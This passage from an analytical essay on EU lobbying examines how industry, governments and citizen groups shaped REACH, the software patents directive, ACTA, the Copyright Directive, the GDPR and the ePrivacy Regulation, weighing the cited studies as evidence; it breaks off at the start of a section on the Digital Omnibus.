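The Commission first estimated that testing the existing chemicals would cost €2.1 billion over twelve years. Its consultants then put the direct costs of REACH at between €1.4 billion and €7 billion, most likely €3.7 billion. The Commission estimated that the leaner proposal of October 2003 would cost €2.3 billion over 11 years, or about 0.04% of the industry's turnover. Cefic first estimated costs of about €8 billion for testing alone, and later total costs of €20–30 billion.

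Even the highest of these figures, €30 billion, would not have ruined the industry. It was 0.6% of the industry's turnover over the 11 years, which the bank ING put at around €5,000 billion. The forecasts of mass unemployment relied on indirect costs. The argument was that producers would stop selling chemicals that weren't worth the cost of registering, and manufacturers who needed those chemicals would then cut production or leave Europe.

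The best-known forecast came from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the German industry federation BDI. Hey and colleagues report its results as production losses of around 3% and up to 1.35 million lost jobs in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory and ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* both cite a worst case of 2.35 million jobs lost and production down by more than 20%, so the figures probably come from different scenarios. In another study, for Parliament's industry committee, Arthur D. Little predicted that production would fall by 24.7% and GDP by 2.9%, according to CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee*.

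Germany's environment agency invited experts to examine the BDI study in February 2003. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*, they praised its detailed work on supply chains, especially in textiles, and thought that it could help the Commission avoid hardship for particular products. They were much more critical of the forecast for the whole economy:

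- The study had no scenario without REACH. About a third of the substances in use would probably disappear within ten years anyway, so it couldn't tell which losses REACH would cause.
- In one scenario, delays in registration and licensing accounted for up to 90% of the lost production, which the experts found implausible.
- Several experts thought the cost of assessing exposure far too high, because companies could use existing data or simple computer models instead of taking new measurements at every workplace.
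- The study did not examine the chemical industry itself, and it assumed that producers would pass their costs straight on to their customers.

In *The True Costs of REACH* (2004), written for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the economists Frank Ackerman and Rachel Massey recalculated registration and testing costs from the bottom up, then added indirect costs. Their estimate of direct costs was about €3.5 billion over 11 years, over 50% more than the Commission's, according to edie, an environmental news site. They put indirect costs at one and a half times the direct costs, whereas the Arthur D. Little study had put them at 650 times. BioPharma-Reporter's *REACH impact claims overblown, says Tufts study* (2004) gave the cost as 0.06% of chemical companies' revenues. The Nordic governments that paid for the work were hardly neutral, since Sweden was one of the strongest supporters of REACH,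 but a direct cost estimate higher than the Commission's counts in the study's favour.

The most damaging evidence against the forecasts came from a study that industry had paid for. The consultancy KPMG looked at individual companies and found in 2005 that large firms would have little trouble paying for registration, though small and medium-sized firms might have some problems. KPMG saw little risk that companies would lose market share or stop producing in Europe. These results are harder to dismiss because environmental groups had called its method biased towards business.

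ChemSec, a campaign group, later concluded that the industry's forecasts had been wrong. That is probably true of the most extreme forecasts. But the actual costs of REACH can't be used to measure how wrong they were, because the BDI study modelled the 2001 White Paper, while companies had to comply with the weaker 2006 law. Lobbying may have prevented some of the forecast costs by weakening the law.

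### Trading expertise for access

Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, describes lobbying as an exchange in which the EU institutions give access to organisations that can supply the information they need. He calls this information "access goods" and divides it into expert knowledge of a market, information about what an industry wants across Europe, and information about what it wants in one country. Large firms are best at supplying expert knowledge because they are active in the market. Associations are better at saying what a whole industry wants because their members have negotiated a common position. Each institution gives the most access to those who offer the information it needs most. Bouwen developed and tested the theory in financial services with 126 interviews. He stresses that access is necessary for influence but doesn't guarantee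 it.

The theory fits how the Commission worked with industry on REACH. Officials needed information that companies had about how they used chemicals and what registration would cost them. In March 2004 the Commission signed an agreement with Cefic and UNICE to collect case studies of businesses, and industry then commissioned KPMG to carry them out. The European Environmental Bureau and the conservation group WWF sat on the working group that monitored the study, but they withdrew their support that July and later complained that they couldn't see the raw data. They could criticise KPMG's method, but they had no company figures of their own to offer as an alternative.

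Barendregt's master's thesis, *Influencing the EU REACH policy process* (2007), used the theory to compare Cefic with Greenpeace, drawing on nine interviews with lobbyists, members of Parliament and a Commission official. Cefic supplied more expert knowledge, but Greenpeace had the more united alliance, since some branches of industry, such as battery makers, lobbied mainly for their own exemptions. Barendregt judged that the two had supplied equal amounts of access goods overall. Because Cefic still had more success, he concluded that the theory could not explain the outcome.

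This test is weak because expert knowledge and representativeness have no common unit in which they can be added, and because Bouwen's theory predicts lobbyists' access rather than their success. Barendregt also counts a ten-tonne registration threshold among Cefic's successes, but the law requires registration from one tonne.

The timing is a better reason to doubt that expertise decided the outcome. Industry made its biggest gains in October 2003, after the leaders of Britain, France and Germany intervened, and in late 2005, after KPMG undermined the worst forecasts. Hey and colleagues report that after the KPMG results came out, industry stopped using impact assessments to fight REACH and turned to Parliament, which worked better. They found that the technical working groups mostly improved the proposal and made it more stable, while political conflict led to the large cuts.

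REACH is also an exception to Stevens's finding that business loses influence when its lobbying becomes public. The German chemical industry bought newspaper advertisements against REACH as early as 2001, and the campaign was still gaining influence four years later. One likely reason is that the campaign was about jobs, which put workers and some of their unions on their employers' side.

### The American campaign

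American chemical companies had help from the US government. The main source on this is *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), which the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform wrote for Representative Henry Waxman. It draws on government emails, cables and memos that a small environmental organisation obtained through freedom of information requests and from anonymous sources.

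In a March 2002 cable, Secretary of State Colin Powell told 36 US diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise concerns about REACH with their host governments, warning that $8.8 billion worth of products was at risk. The figure came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, and the documents contain no sign that the government had checked it.

A year later, a US trade official asked the chemical industry and the chipmaker Intel to draw up "themes" for the government to use against REACH. All 11 themes from the resulting meeting reappeared in a second Powell cable, which went to posts in the EU on 29 April 2003. An email about the meeting listed six countries to target, including Germany, France and the UK, and named industry representatives to coordinate work on particular countries. It also mentioned the need to "neutralize" the environmental arguments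 of the Swedes and Finns. According to the email, only "EU heavyweights" could get the Commission to stop. Five months later, Blair, Chirac and Schröder wrote their letter.

The minority staff point out that the October 2003 proposal exempted polymers and relaxed the rules on finished goods, as the US government had asked. The American Chemistry Council told its members that its efforts, including "a major intervention by the U.S. government", had led to "significant concessions". These documents are strong evidence that industry and government coordinated their lobbying, but weaker evidence that it changed the proposal. Democrats published the report in an election year, and a trade association has an interest in telling its members that their money was well spent. European producers also wanted many of the same changes, and they had closer ties to the three leaders than Washington did.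 An anonymous EU diplomat told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by German industry had been "really crucial".

### Why REACH passed and why it became weaker

In *Coalition Politics and Chemicals Management in a Regulatory Ambitious Europe*, Selin (2007) argues that a relatively small coalition of officials, member states, and environmental and health groups got REACH passed despite so much resistance, largely because the coalition had influential members in the Commission, the Council and Parliament. Sweden, for example, had joined the EU in 1995 with strict chemicals rules that it wanted to keep, and both the Environment Commissioner, Margot Wallström, and Parliament's first rapporteur on the subject, Inger Schörling, were Swedish.

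Hey and colleagues agree that a few governments and the environment department started the reform, but think this coalition was too weak to win alone. In their view, it helped that the enterprise department had co-written the proposal. For several years that department had to defend REACH in public, even the parts it disliked, and industry had to look for allies elsewhere.

*All access points are not created equal* (2008) examines why Parliament's environment committee did less for environmental groups on REACH than on the End-of-Life Vehicles Directive, a 2000 law on scrapping and recycling cars. It argues that access to a committee is valuable only if the group has a privileged relationship with the committee and other politicians defer to that committee. Both are less likely when a law imposes concentrated costs on producers, because politicians then worry about competitiveness and other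 committees get involved. This fits events in November 2005, when Sacconi needed Nassauer's agreement to save REACH. But the vehicles directive also imposed costs on a concentrated industry, so the type of cost can't be the whole explanation.

These two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines, much as Dür and colleagues and Klüver did. Compared with the old system, the reversion point, the environmental coalition won a great deal, since producers now have to register tens of thousands of substances they used to sell with hardly any data. Compared with the White Paper, industry won most of the changes to registration. The coalition Selin describes explains why there was a law at all, and the committee's limited power helps explain why Parliament accepted the cuts.

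Opinion was more mixed than in a conflict between two solid blocs. Lindgren and Persson surveyed 651 people who had taken part in the debate and placed them on a scale from 0 (against more EU regulation of chemicals) to 1 (in favour). Environmental representatives averaged 0.82 and industry representatives 0.57. Workers' representatives were about halfway between. Consumer representatives were so close to industry that the difference could be due to chance, although only 29 of them took part in the survey.

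The interest that respondents represented explained about 16% of the differences in their views, while their country's wealth and the size of its chemical industry together explained less than 0.5%. The survey measured the views of individuals, many of them officials who worked on REACH, so it doesn't show what national leaders would do under pressure. That may be why its results seem to conflict with the letter from the leaders of three countries with large chemical industries. The survey is also a poor guide to opinion in Parliament, where only 16% of the people contacted replied.

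## Software patents in 2005 and the ACTA treaty in 2012

In the REACH dispute, industry campaigned publicly about jobs and won concessions. Two intellectual property measures, a directive on software patents and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), instead provoked public campaigns against large firms. Companies that owned many patents or copyrights supported the measures, while small software firms, programmers and citizen groups opposed them. Parliament rejected the directive in July 2005 and ACTA in July 2012. It has rejected only about a dozen pieces of legislation since 1979, according to *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* (Crespy and Parks, 2017).

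### The software patents directive

The European Patent Convention of 1973, which is separate from EU law, rules out patents on computer programs "as such". Patent offices disagreed about what that meant, and the European Patent Office granted software-related patents rather liberally, according to Pinsent Masons' *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*. In 2002 the Commission proposed a directive on "computer-implemented inventions" to make practice uniform, saying the directive would broadly leave the limits of patentability where they were. Opponents feared that it would turn the European Patent Office's generous practice into law and let large companies sue small ones out of business.

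The Commission had already consulted the public online. It received 1,450 replies in two months, and 91% of them opposed software patents, as Leifeld and Haunss report in *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*. The main group campaigning against them was the Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), which activists had set up in 1999. Siemens, Nokia, Microsoft, SAP and EICTA, the technology industry's European association, were on the other side.

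In September 2003 Parliament amended the directive to reverse its purpose. The amendments stated that data processing was not a field of technology under patent law, and let anyone use a patented technique where programs needed it to exchange data. The Council, with the Commission's support, then removed almost all of these amendments. In February 2005 Parliament asked for a fresh start, but the Commission refused, according to FFII's *European Parliament says No to software patents* (2005). The Council formally adopted its own text in March, and Parliament rejected it on 6 July by 648 votes to 14.

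### Why large firms could accept rejection

Because this was the second reading, Parliament needed an absolute majority of 367 votes to amend or reject the Council's text. If it did neither, the text would become law. A vote on amendments was therefore risky for both sides. Opponents of software patents might have fallen short of 367 and been left with the Council's text, while the large firms might have ended up with an amended law stricter than existing practice. According to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), the rapporteur, Michel Rocard, said before the vote that Parliament was split fifty-fifty and that all the political groups preferred rejection to the risk of a result they couldn't accept.

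| Outcome | For large patent-holding firms | For opponents of software patents |
|---|---|---|
| Council's text | Best: EU law confirms the patents | Worst |
| Rejection | Acceptable: the Patent Office keeps granting them | Acceptable: no EU law confirms them |
| Parliament's 2003 text | Worst: EU law rules out most of them | Best |

The firms also knew that rejection would leave existing practice unchanged for some time, because the Commission had told Parliament the day before that it would not submit a new proposal. Leifeld and Haunss report that the software industry spent €4 million on the last phase of the campaign, which "possibly saved them from an amended directive" that would have clearly banned software patents.

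Press reports of the industry's reaction differ. European Sources Online's *Drive fails for common software patents in EU* (2005) says most technology companies were relieved, but Information Age's *EU rejects software patents* (2005) says EICTA complained that the result would reduce innovation and discourage investors. Both reports can be true if rejection was most large firms' second choice.

Dür and colleagues' formula for lobbying success can't show who won, because every group scores 0 when a proposal fails. Opponents did much better than they would have under the Council's text, but they did not get the ban Parliament had voted for two years earlier.

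### Who led the argument in the press

Leifeld and Haunss argue that the opponents won because they dominated the public debate. They collected 124 newspaper articles published in Germany, Britain, France and Poland between 1997 and 2005, and coded 338 statements for or against the directive. They recorded the speaker and the reason given for each statement, then linked speakers who had used the same reasons. The speakers formed two camps that shared almost no arguments. Until early 2004, the opponents had about 20 active speakers and the supporters had about 10. In the last phase, the opponents had 36 and the supporters had 26.

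Supporters expected to win the economic argument, but opponents made 41 of the 55 statements about the competitiveness of small firms and 29 of the 47 about innovation. Supporters made more statements than opponents only on research and on the competitiveness of the European economy as a whole. Opponents also linked these economic points to monopolies and democratic procedure, which supporters hardly discussed.

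The study is good evidence of who led the debate, but Leifeld and Haunss concede that they can't measure how far the debate swayed individual members. Members of Parliament made nearly 19% of the statements, more than any other type of speaker, so part of what the study counts as public debate came from Parliament itself. The opponents' lead explains the amendments of 2003 better than the rejection of 2005. If that lead had still been decisive in 2005, Parliament should have restored its amendments, but supporters had narrowed the gap and Parliament was evenly divided.

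### ACTA and the protests of early 2012

The EU negotiated ACTA, a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights, with the United States, Japan and eight other countries. It covered counterfeit goods and online copyright infringement. The talks were confidential, and even legislatures knew little about their content, but some industry representatives, including IBM and Time Warner, saw documents as "cleared advisors" (Farrand, *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*, 2015). The public first learned of the talks from a leak in 2008.

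Digital-rights groups first campaigned against ACTA's secrecy, the issue on which they could most easily find a majority. Working with the Greens in 2010, they persuaded a large majority of members of Parliament to sign a demand for access to the documents. They had less success on the treaty's content. That November, Parliament adopted a resolution from the conservative groups that called ACTA a step in the right direction. By late 2011 the campaigners were growing discouraged and considering going to court instead.

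Their prospects changed on 18 January 2012, when Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages in protest at the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill in the US Congress. The blackout drew attention in Europe to ACTA, much as Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance later drew attention to data protection. Within days 15,000 people demonstrated in Kraków. The EU and 22 member states signed the treaty in late January anyway, and Parliament's rapporteur, the French socialist Kader Arif, resigned in protest at what he described as an attempt by the right to rush it through.

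In early February, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, announced that Poland would not ratify ACTA, which he had previously called a success of the Polish presidency. Germany, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and several other countries stopped or delayed their own ratification procedures. On 11 February, more than 25,000 people protested in Germany. The Commission referred the treaty to the EU's Court of Justice. Rowlands attributes the referral to the public backlash (*Support for ACTA wanes following mass protests*).

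Parliament's party groups took longer. The Greens had always been opposed, but the Social Democrats were divided. Some belonged to parties whose governments had signed the treaty, and many Italian, Spanish and Portuguese members wanted protection against counterfeit textiles. Arif's successor, David Martin, organised debates to persuade the group to oppose ACTA, while digital-rights groups lobbied undecided members. According to Crespy and Parks, the lobbying groups divided the work, with the more expert ones approaching receptive conservatives and the grassroots ones approaching Social Democrats and Liberals. The Social Democrats and Liberals both came out against ACTA in April.

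The conservative European People's Party, which still supported the treaty, tried to postpone the vote until the Court had ruled, according to Agence Europe's *ACTA is dead and buried in Europe* (2012). When that failed, many of the treaty's remaining supporters abstained. On 4 July, 478 members voted against ACTA, 39 voted in favour and 165 abstained. The margin therefore overstates how many members had changed their minds about the treaty.

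Supporters thought the protesters had misunderstood the treaty. Trade Commissioner Karel De Gucht called the protests full of misapprehension and denied that ACTA was an attack on liberty, as Horten (2012) reported in *ACTA protests set DeGucht on counter-attack*. He had a point about criminal penalties, because the final text required them only for commercial activity, whereas a 2010 draft had extended them to deliberate copying without any financial motive. The complaint about secrecy was harder to answer, because some firms that stood to benefit had seen documents that elected members had not.

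### How much the citizen groups caused

According to Dür and Mateo (2014), ACTA was defeated because a few citizen groups with little money drew more attention to the treaty, which brought in more groups, and the growing opposition persuaded decision-makers not to ratify it. Dür and Mateo interviewed 80 groups from both sides in late 2012 and early 2013. In an earlier conference paper, *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, they add that the campaign forced business to lobby in public too, which it was poorly prepared to do.

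Press coverage fits this account. Farrand counted 25 stories about ACTA on BBC News and in the Guardian and the Telegraph up to the end of 2011, and 39 in the six months before the vote. He contrasts this with a directive passed in 2011 that extended the copyright term for sound recordings, about which he found only 13 stories in the British press. The Commission relied on a study paid for by the record industry and largely disregarded one it had commissioned itself, which recommended no extension.

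The first link in Dür and Mateo's chain is the least certain. According to Crespy and Parks, the early protests in Central and Eastern Europe were unconnected to the groups that had been lobbying in Brussels, which had attracted little attention before the American blackout. The groups' influence is clearer afterwards, when they helped spread the protests westwards and turned them into votes. The interviews can't fully resolve this, because people who have just won a campaign may overrate their part in it.

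Parliament also had its own reasons to reject ACTA. The treaty was the first trade agreement it rejected under the powers it had gained from the Lisbon Treaty in 2009, and the vote showed other institutions that they could not take Parliament's consent for granted. Parliament could only accept or reject the treaty, so it couldn't satisfy the protesters by amending the chapter on the internet.

### When outside lobbying works

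Successful protests attract more research than failed ones, so a broader sample is a better guide. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) combined media coverage with more than 200 interviews about 78 EU proposals. Overall, outside lobbying was neither more nor less successful than inside lobbying. It succeeded when a group's position had popular support in the media debate and when the group worked in a coalition. De Bruycker (2016) advises in *David and Goliath in Brussels* that groups with unpopular positions usually do better behind the scenes.

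This helps explain why business gained little by campaigning publicly over ACTA. It also makes the direction of causation harder to establish, because a group may campaign publicly when it sees that opinion is already on its side.

A coalition's make-up also affects its success. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions, such as those between trade associations and citizen groups, did better on salient issues, while coalitions of similar members did better on issues that attracted little attention. A diverse coalition can show politicians that a position has broad support, but its members find it harder to agree and may damage their reputations by working together. The opponents of software patents fit the pattern for salient issues, because small firms could make the economic case while citizen groups talked about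 democracy. Opponents of ACTA likewise included people worried about generic medicines and others worried about file sharing.

Protest also needs an institution that can act on it. Crespy and Parks contrast ACTA with the protests against austerity after the financial crisis, which were large but had little effect on EU decisions. National governments made most of those decisions among themselves, so there was no vote in Parliament for the protesters to influence.

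### The Copyright Directive of 2019

Parliament had a vote on the Copyright Directive and approved it despite protests comparable to those against ACTA. The Commission proposed the directive in 2016. Its most disputed article made platforms such as YouTube liable for copyrighted works that users uploaded, unless the platforms had tried to obtain licences and keep unlicensed material off their sites. Opponents argued that platforms would have to install automatic filters, which would also block parody and quotation. More than five million people signed a petition against the directive, and tens of thousands marched in German cities three days before the final vote. Parliament adopted it on 26 March 2019 by 348 votes to 274.

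Business was more united behind ACTA than behind the Copyright Directive, yet ACTA failed. Division within business therefore did more than weaken the rights holders' side, because it also gave them a large corporate opponent in Google. The company stood to pay more for music and news, and YouTube's chief executive publicly urged the site's video makers to oppose the directive. The directive's supporters could present the dispute as one between European culture and American platforms, whereas ACTA's supporters had mostly faced opposition from citizens.

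Musicians, writers and film-makers also campaigned for the directive, and news publishers stood to gain a new right to payment when platforms reused their articles. Both sides could claim to speak for people besides large companies. In De Bruycker and Beyers's terms, neither side had clear popular support in the media debate. Both coalitions could also draw on the diversity that Junk considers an advantage.

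Some supporters went further and claimed that the platforms had steered the protest. They pointed to the mass emails that members of Parliament received, many with identical wording. Google did lobby against the directive, but that doesn't show that it directed the demonstrators. The identical wording is also weak evidence, because campaigners supply ready-made emails in most disputes. The claim may still have mattered if it led members to discount the messages as a measure of public opinion.

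The procedure also let supporters of the copyright directive offer concessions, which ACTA's supporters could not do. After Parliament refused in July 2018 to open negotiations on its committee's text, members could amend it, and they approved a revised version that September. The final law exempted non-profit encyclopaedias such as Wikipedia and put lighter duties on small new platforms.

All these explanations have to account for how close the protesters came to winning. On the day of the final vote, a motion that would have let members vote separately on the disputed articles failed by 317 votes to 312. Enough members to reverse the result later said they had pressed the wrong button, but corrections to the record don't change the outcome of a vote. In the Council, six governments, including those of Poland and Italy, voted against the directive in April. Germany could have given them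 a blocking minority, but it voted in favour despite the marches and attached a statement that it hoped to avoid upload filters.

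## The data protection regulation (GDPR) and the failed ePrivacy Regulation

Since 2012 the Commission has proposed three major changes to the EU's privacy rules, and mostly the same companies and campaign groups have fought over each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in 2016 and made privacy violations far more expensive. The ePrivacy Regulation would have restricted online tracking, but the Commission gave up on it in 2025 after eight years. The Digital Omnibus would relax parts of the GDPR, and in December 2026 it was stuck in Parliament.

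### The proposal of 2012

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each country had turned into national law in its own way. The Commission estimated that these differences cost businesses almost €3 billion a year. In January 2012 it proposed a single set of rules under which a company active in several countries would deal mainly with one regulator. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) calls this "one-stop shop" arguably the most widely supported idea in the proposal. Companies therefore had a reason to want a new law, even though they disliked much of the rest of the proposal.

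Hildén compared each institution's text with the papers lobbyists submitted. Businesses dominated the consultations before the proposal, yet the Commission's text was closer to what privacy groups wanted. It required explicit consent and default settings that collect as little data as possible. It allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, at a time when the British regulator could impose at most £500,000. Businesses won on collective lawsuits, which the Commission left out. The Commission also put police use of personal data in a separate directive, which avoided a fight with governments over surveillance.

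DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, said the rules would create "useless paper trails". *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) reports that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) hinted that firms might invest elsewhere. American officials warned members of Parliament about lost jobs and said the law would make it harder to fight crime. The complaint about costs had some basis. The Commission expected savings of about €2.3 billion a year, but Hildén considers its estimates for data protection officers and risk assessments "wildly optimistic".

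### LobbyPlag and the copied amendments

Members of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, which led on the proposal, tabled more than 3,100 amendments. Digital-rights activists, including the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, set up the LobbyPlag project to find out where the wording came from. They compared amendments word by word with 76 leaked lobby papers. They also judged that 1,263 of the committee's amendments would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither.

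Five conservative members on different committees had submitted the same definition of "pseudonymous data", copied word for word from AmCham EU. Data are pseudonymous when a code replaces the person's name. The companies wanted lighter rules for such data, but the rest of the record can still identify the person if it is detailed enough. Green and Pirate members likewise copied text from the digital-rights groups EDRi and Bits of Freedom.

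These matches are better evidence than a list of meetings because they show whose words a member used. They don't show that a lobbyist changed anyone's mind, since most members copied from groups they already agreed with. The ratings are weaker evidence because campaigners assigned them and the totals count trivial and important amendments equally.

Most amendments also never become law. Hildén ran plagiarism software on the position Parliament adopted and found few long passages from the leaked papers. Only one passage from AmCham EU's paper looked copied. But Parliament accepted a separate category for pseudonymous data, so the companies got their idea into the text even though most of their wording disappeared.

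### Parliament before and after Snowden

On 6 June 2013, Viviane Reding, the Commissioner responsible for the proposal, said that the protection offered by the 1995 directive was her "absolute red line", and she no longer promised to improve on it. The next day, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about a programme that collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other American companies.

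Rossi found that coverage of internet privacy in leading newspapers in the five largest member states tripled after the Snowden disclosures. Commissioner Reding and Parliament's rapporteur, the German Green Jan Philipp Albrecht, began to present the GDPR as Europe's answer to American surveillance. DigitalEurope's director objected that they were confusing government spying with commercial use of data. He had a point, because the GDPR regulates companies and could not stop a foreign intelligence agency. But the American government had lobbied alongside the companies, which made it harder for the companies to distance themselves from the government.

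The civil liberties committee approved a stricter text in October 2013 with one vote against. Albrecht said the committee had accepted his stronger amendments in two hours, to everyone's surprise. In March 2014, 621 members voted for the text in plenary. The text raised the maximum fine to 5% of turnover or €100 million. It also barred companies from handing data to a foreign authority solely because a foreign court ordered it, unless a legal assistance treaty covered the request.

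Parliament's text kept some of what companies had asked for. It presumed that profiling based only on pseudonymous data would not significantly affect anyone. Parliament also deleted a clause that would have made consent invalid where one side had much more power than the other, as AmCham EU and two financial associations had requested.

### Who gained from the final text

The Council took until June 2015 to agree its position. Hildén found that the position mostly aligned with business interests, and thinks that national publishers and direct marketers gained the most. Large technology companies gained less, because governments had added national exceptions, 48 by EDRi's count, to what was meant to be a single set of rules.

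Some lobbyists targeted national governments. Bits of Freedom used freedom of information requests to obtain lobbyists' messages to the Dutch government, and found that the business federation VNO-NCW had sent the most. The government's position resembled the one in the lobbyists' letters, but Bits of Freedom conceded that officials might have settled on it before the letters arrived.

Negotiators reached a deal in trilogue in December 2015. On four disputed points, the texts compare as follows:

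| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit | Explicit, and as easy to withdraw as to give | Unambiguous; explicit only for sensitive data | Unambiguous, by a clear action; explicit for sensitive data; as easy to withdraw as to give |
| Legitimate interest | Interests of the company using the data | Adds interests of third parties | Adds third parties and mentions direct marketing | Close to the Council |
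| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover | 5% or €100 million | 2% of turnover | 4% or €20 million |
| Profiling | Right to avoid automated measures with serious effects | Broader right to object to profiling | Right covers automated decisions, not profiling as such | Close to the Council |

On consent, the GDPR gave advertisers more than the Commission had proposed, but it also gave privacy groups more than the 1995 directive had. Advertisers had asked the EU to keep the word "unambiguous" from the directive, and it did. But the final law also requires a clear action, so companies cannot infer consent from silence or a pre-ticked box, as some had wanted.

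Legitimate interest is a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. Businesses were mostly defending a ground they already had under the 1995 directive. The GDPR's reference to direct marketing was an added gain for marketers, although people can always refuse to have their data used that way.

Privacy groups did best on fines, which ended up at twice the rate the Commission proposed. Businesses did better on profiling. People gained protection against important decisions made entirely by computer, but companies can still build detailed profiles if they have a legal ground for using the data.

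### Whether Snowden saved the GDPR

Rossi argues that companies were shaping the law until the disclosures drew public attention to it, and that privacy advocates then took over. The best evidence of the companies' earlier influence is that other parliamentary committees had by then adopted opinions that reflected companies' preferences. These opinions are stronger evidence than the number of hostile amendments, because the civil liberties committee hadn't yet voted on any of the amendments.

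*The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) argues that intense public attention weakens foreign firms by making EU institutions worry about their own legitimacy, which gives citizen groups an opening to attack the firms' power. On this account, the disclosures changed members' minds only because campaigners and sympathetic politicians used them. Laurer and Seidl studied 103 participants in the debate. According to Hildén's summary, they found that the GDPR's supporters were a smaller and looser coalition than its opponents before June 2013 and a larger, tighter one afterwards.

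Companies were also divided over the law. Hildén reports that telecoms companies strongly supported applying it to firms outside the EU, since they competed with American technology companies in many ways. Before the proposal came out, the European Banking Federation welcomed more harmonised rules, while the British Bankers' Association opposed new legislation. Parts of the law therefore had business support for reasons unrelated to Snowden's disclosures.

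Snowden's disclosures also can't explain why the Commission's proposal, which came out 17 months before them, was strict. A thesis by Janciute concludes that institutional factors were decisive and treats the disclosures as an outside event to which the institutions responded.

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the Council. Hildén found that public attention had no significant effect there, and that the final law resembled the Council's position more than Parliament's. Officials and campaigners had described Germany, for example, as one of the fiercest opponents of the GDPR. Angela Merkel publicly backed the law after the disclosures, but in December 2013 an anonymous source told *Der Spiegel* that Germany was still slowing the talks down.

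The disclosures probably saved Parliament's position, but not the law as a whole. Their most likely lasting effect is a higher maximum fine. The Commission and the Council both wanted a maximum of 2%, and Parliament's committee voted for 5% only after the disclosures, so the final 4% is due in large part to Parliament. Nobody has shown that the GDPR would otherwise have collapsed or ended up weaker than the 1995 directive.

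### The ePrivacy Regulation, 2017–2025

A separate directive from 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. Since 2009 it has also required websites to get consent before they store or read most information on a user's device, which is why they show cookie banners. Its drafters had telephone companies in mind, and for years it didn't cover services such as WhatsApp and Skype. In January 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace it. The proposal would have:

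- protected messages and internet calls in the same way as ordinary phone calls, including metadata such as who contacted whom and when
- allowed most tracking only with consent, with no general exception for a company's legitimate interests
- made browsers ask users, when they installed them, whether to block tracking by third parties.

The Commission wanted the ePrivacy Regulation to apply from May 2018, on the same day as the GDPR. In October 2017, Parliament agreed a position that went further than the Commission's proposal. It wanted to make browsers block tracking by default and stop websites from shutting out people who refused to be tracked. The vote was 318 to 280, far closer than the vote on the GDPR.

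Publishers and advertisers argued that the ePrivacy Regulation would cut the advertising income that pays for free news, and that it duplicated the GDPR. They also warned that the browser rule would give browser makers, above all Google and Apple, control over tracking. This objection was serious, and it came partly from European newspapers that had no interest in helping Google. Telecoms companies wanted more freedom to use metadata.

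The Council couldn't agree on the ePrivacy Regulation for four years. The Austrian presidency dropped the browser rule in 2018. Governments rejected a Finnish compromise in November 2019. Croatia then proposed allowing some tracking on grounds of legitimate interest, but Germany removed that provision. Portugal brokered a position in February 2021, but the trilogues that followed made little progress. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated.

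### Delay as a lobbying aim

In October 2021, an American court released a less redacted version of an antitrust complaint against Google by Texas and other states. The complaint quoted an internal document from July 2019 that Google had prepared for a meeting with Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. According to the document, Google had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the ePrivacy Regulation and had been working behind the scenes with the other companies. Google disputed the states' allegations.

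The document is strong evidence of what Google wanted but, like ExxonMobil's boast about Omnibus I, weaker evidence that the company caused the result. By July 2019 the proposal had been in the Council for two and a half years, and governments had their own reasons to hesitate.

One of those reasons was data retention, which requires telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and connections so that the police can search them later. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive that required this in 2014, and in later judgments it used the existing ePrivacy rules to limit what national governments could require. France and several other governments wanted the new regulation to loosen these limits. The Council's 2021 position allowed data retention and excluded national security work from the regulation's scope, even where private companies did it for the state. Parliament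 refused to accept this.

The Commission had avoided much of this conflict with the GDPR by putting police use of data in a separate law. It couldn't easily do the same with the ePrivacy Regulation, because the records governments wanted to keep were the ones the regulation was supposed to protect.

Companies also had less reason to want a deal. Under the GDPR they stood to gain a single set of rules, whereas the ePrivacy Regulation offered the advertising industry little it didn't already have. If the talks failed, the 2002 directive would stay in force, and companies had already adapted to it. The case for replacing it also weakened in December 2020, when another EU law brought messaging services within the directive's scope.

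Delay is an easy aim for a lobbyist in this situation because it doesn't require a blocking minority. Giving a few governments another question to raise may be enough, and new presidencies often start with a new draft. The companies keep their income while the proposal ages. Dür and colleagues' formula doesn't capture this benefit because it scores only the final outcome, so a proposal that fails after eight years gets the same score as one that fails after eight weeks.

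Public attention did not end the deadlock either. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. The scandal concerned tracking and profiling much more directly than Snowden's documents did. But Parliament had already adopted its position, and the Council had no deadline to vote.

### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

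On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR itself, as part of an omnibus that it said would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. A companion proposal on the AI Act became law in July 2026, while the data proposal moved more slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, sets out the main changes:

- Data would not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind them. The Commission based this on a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice.
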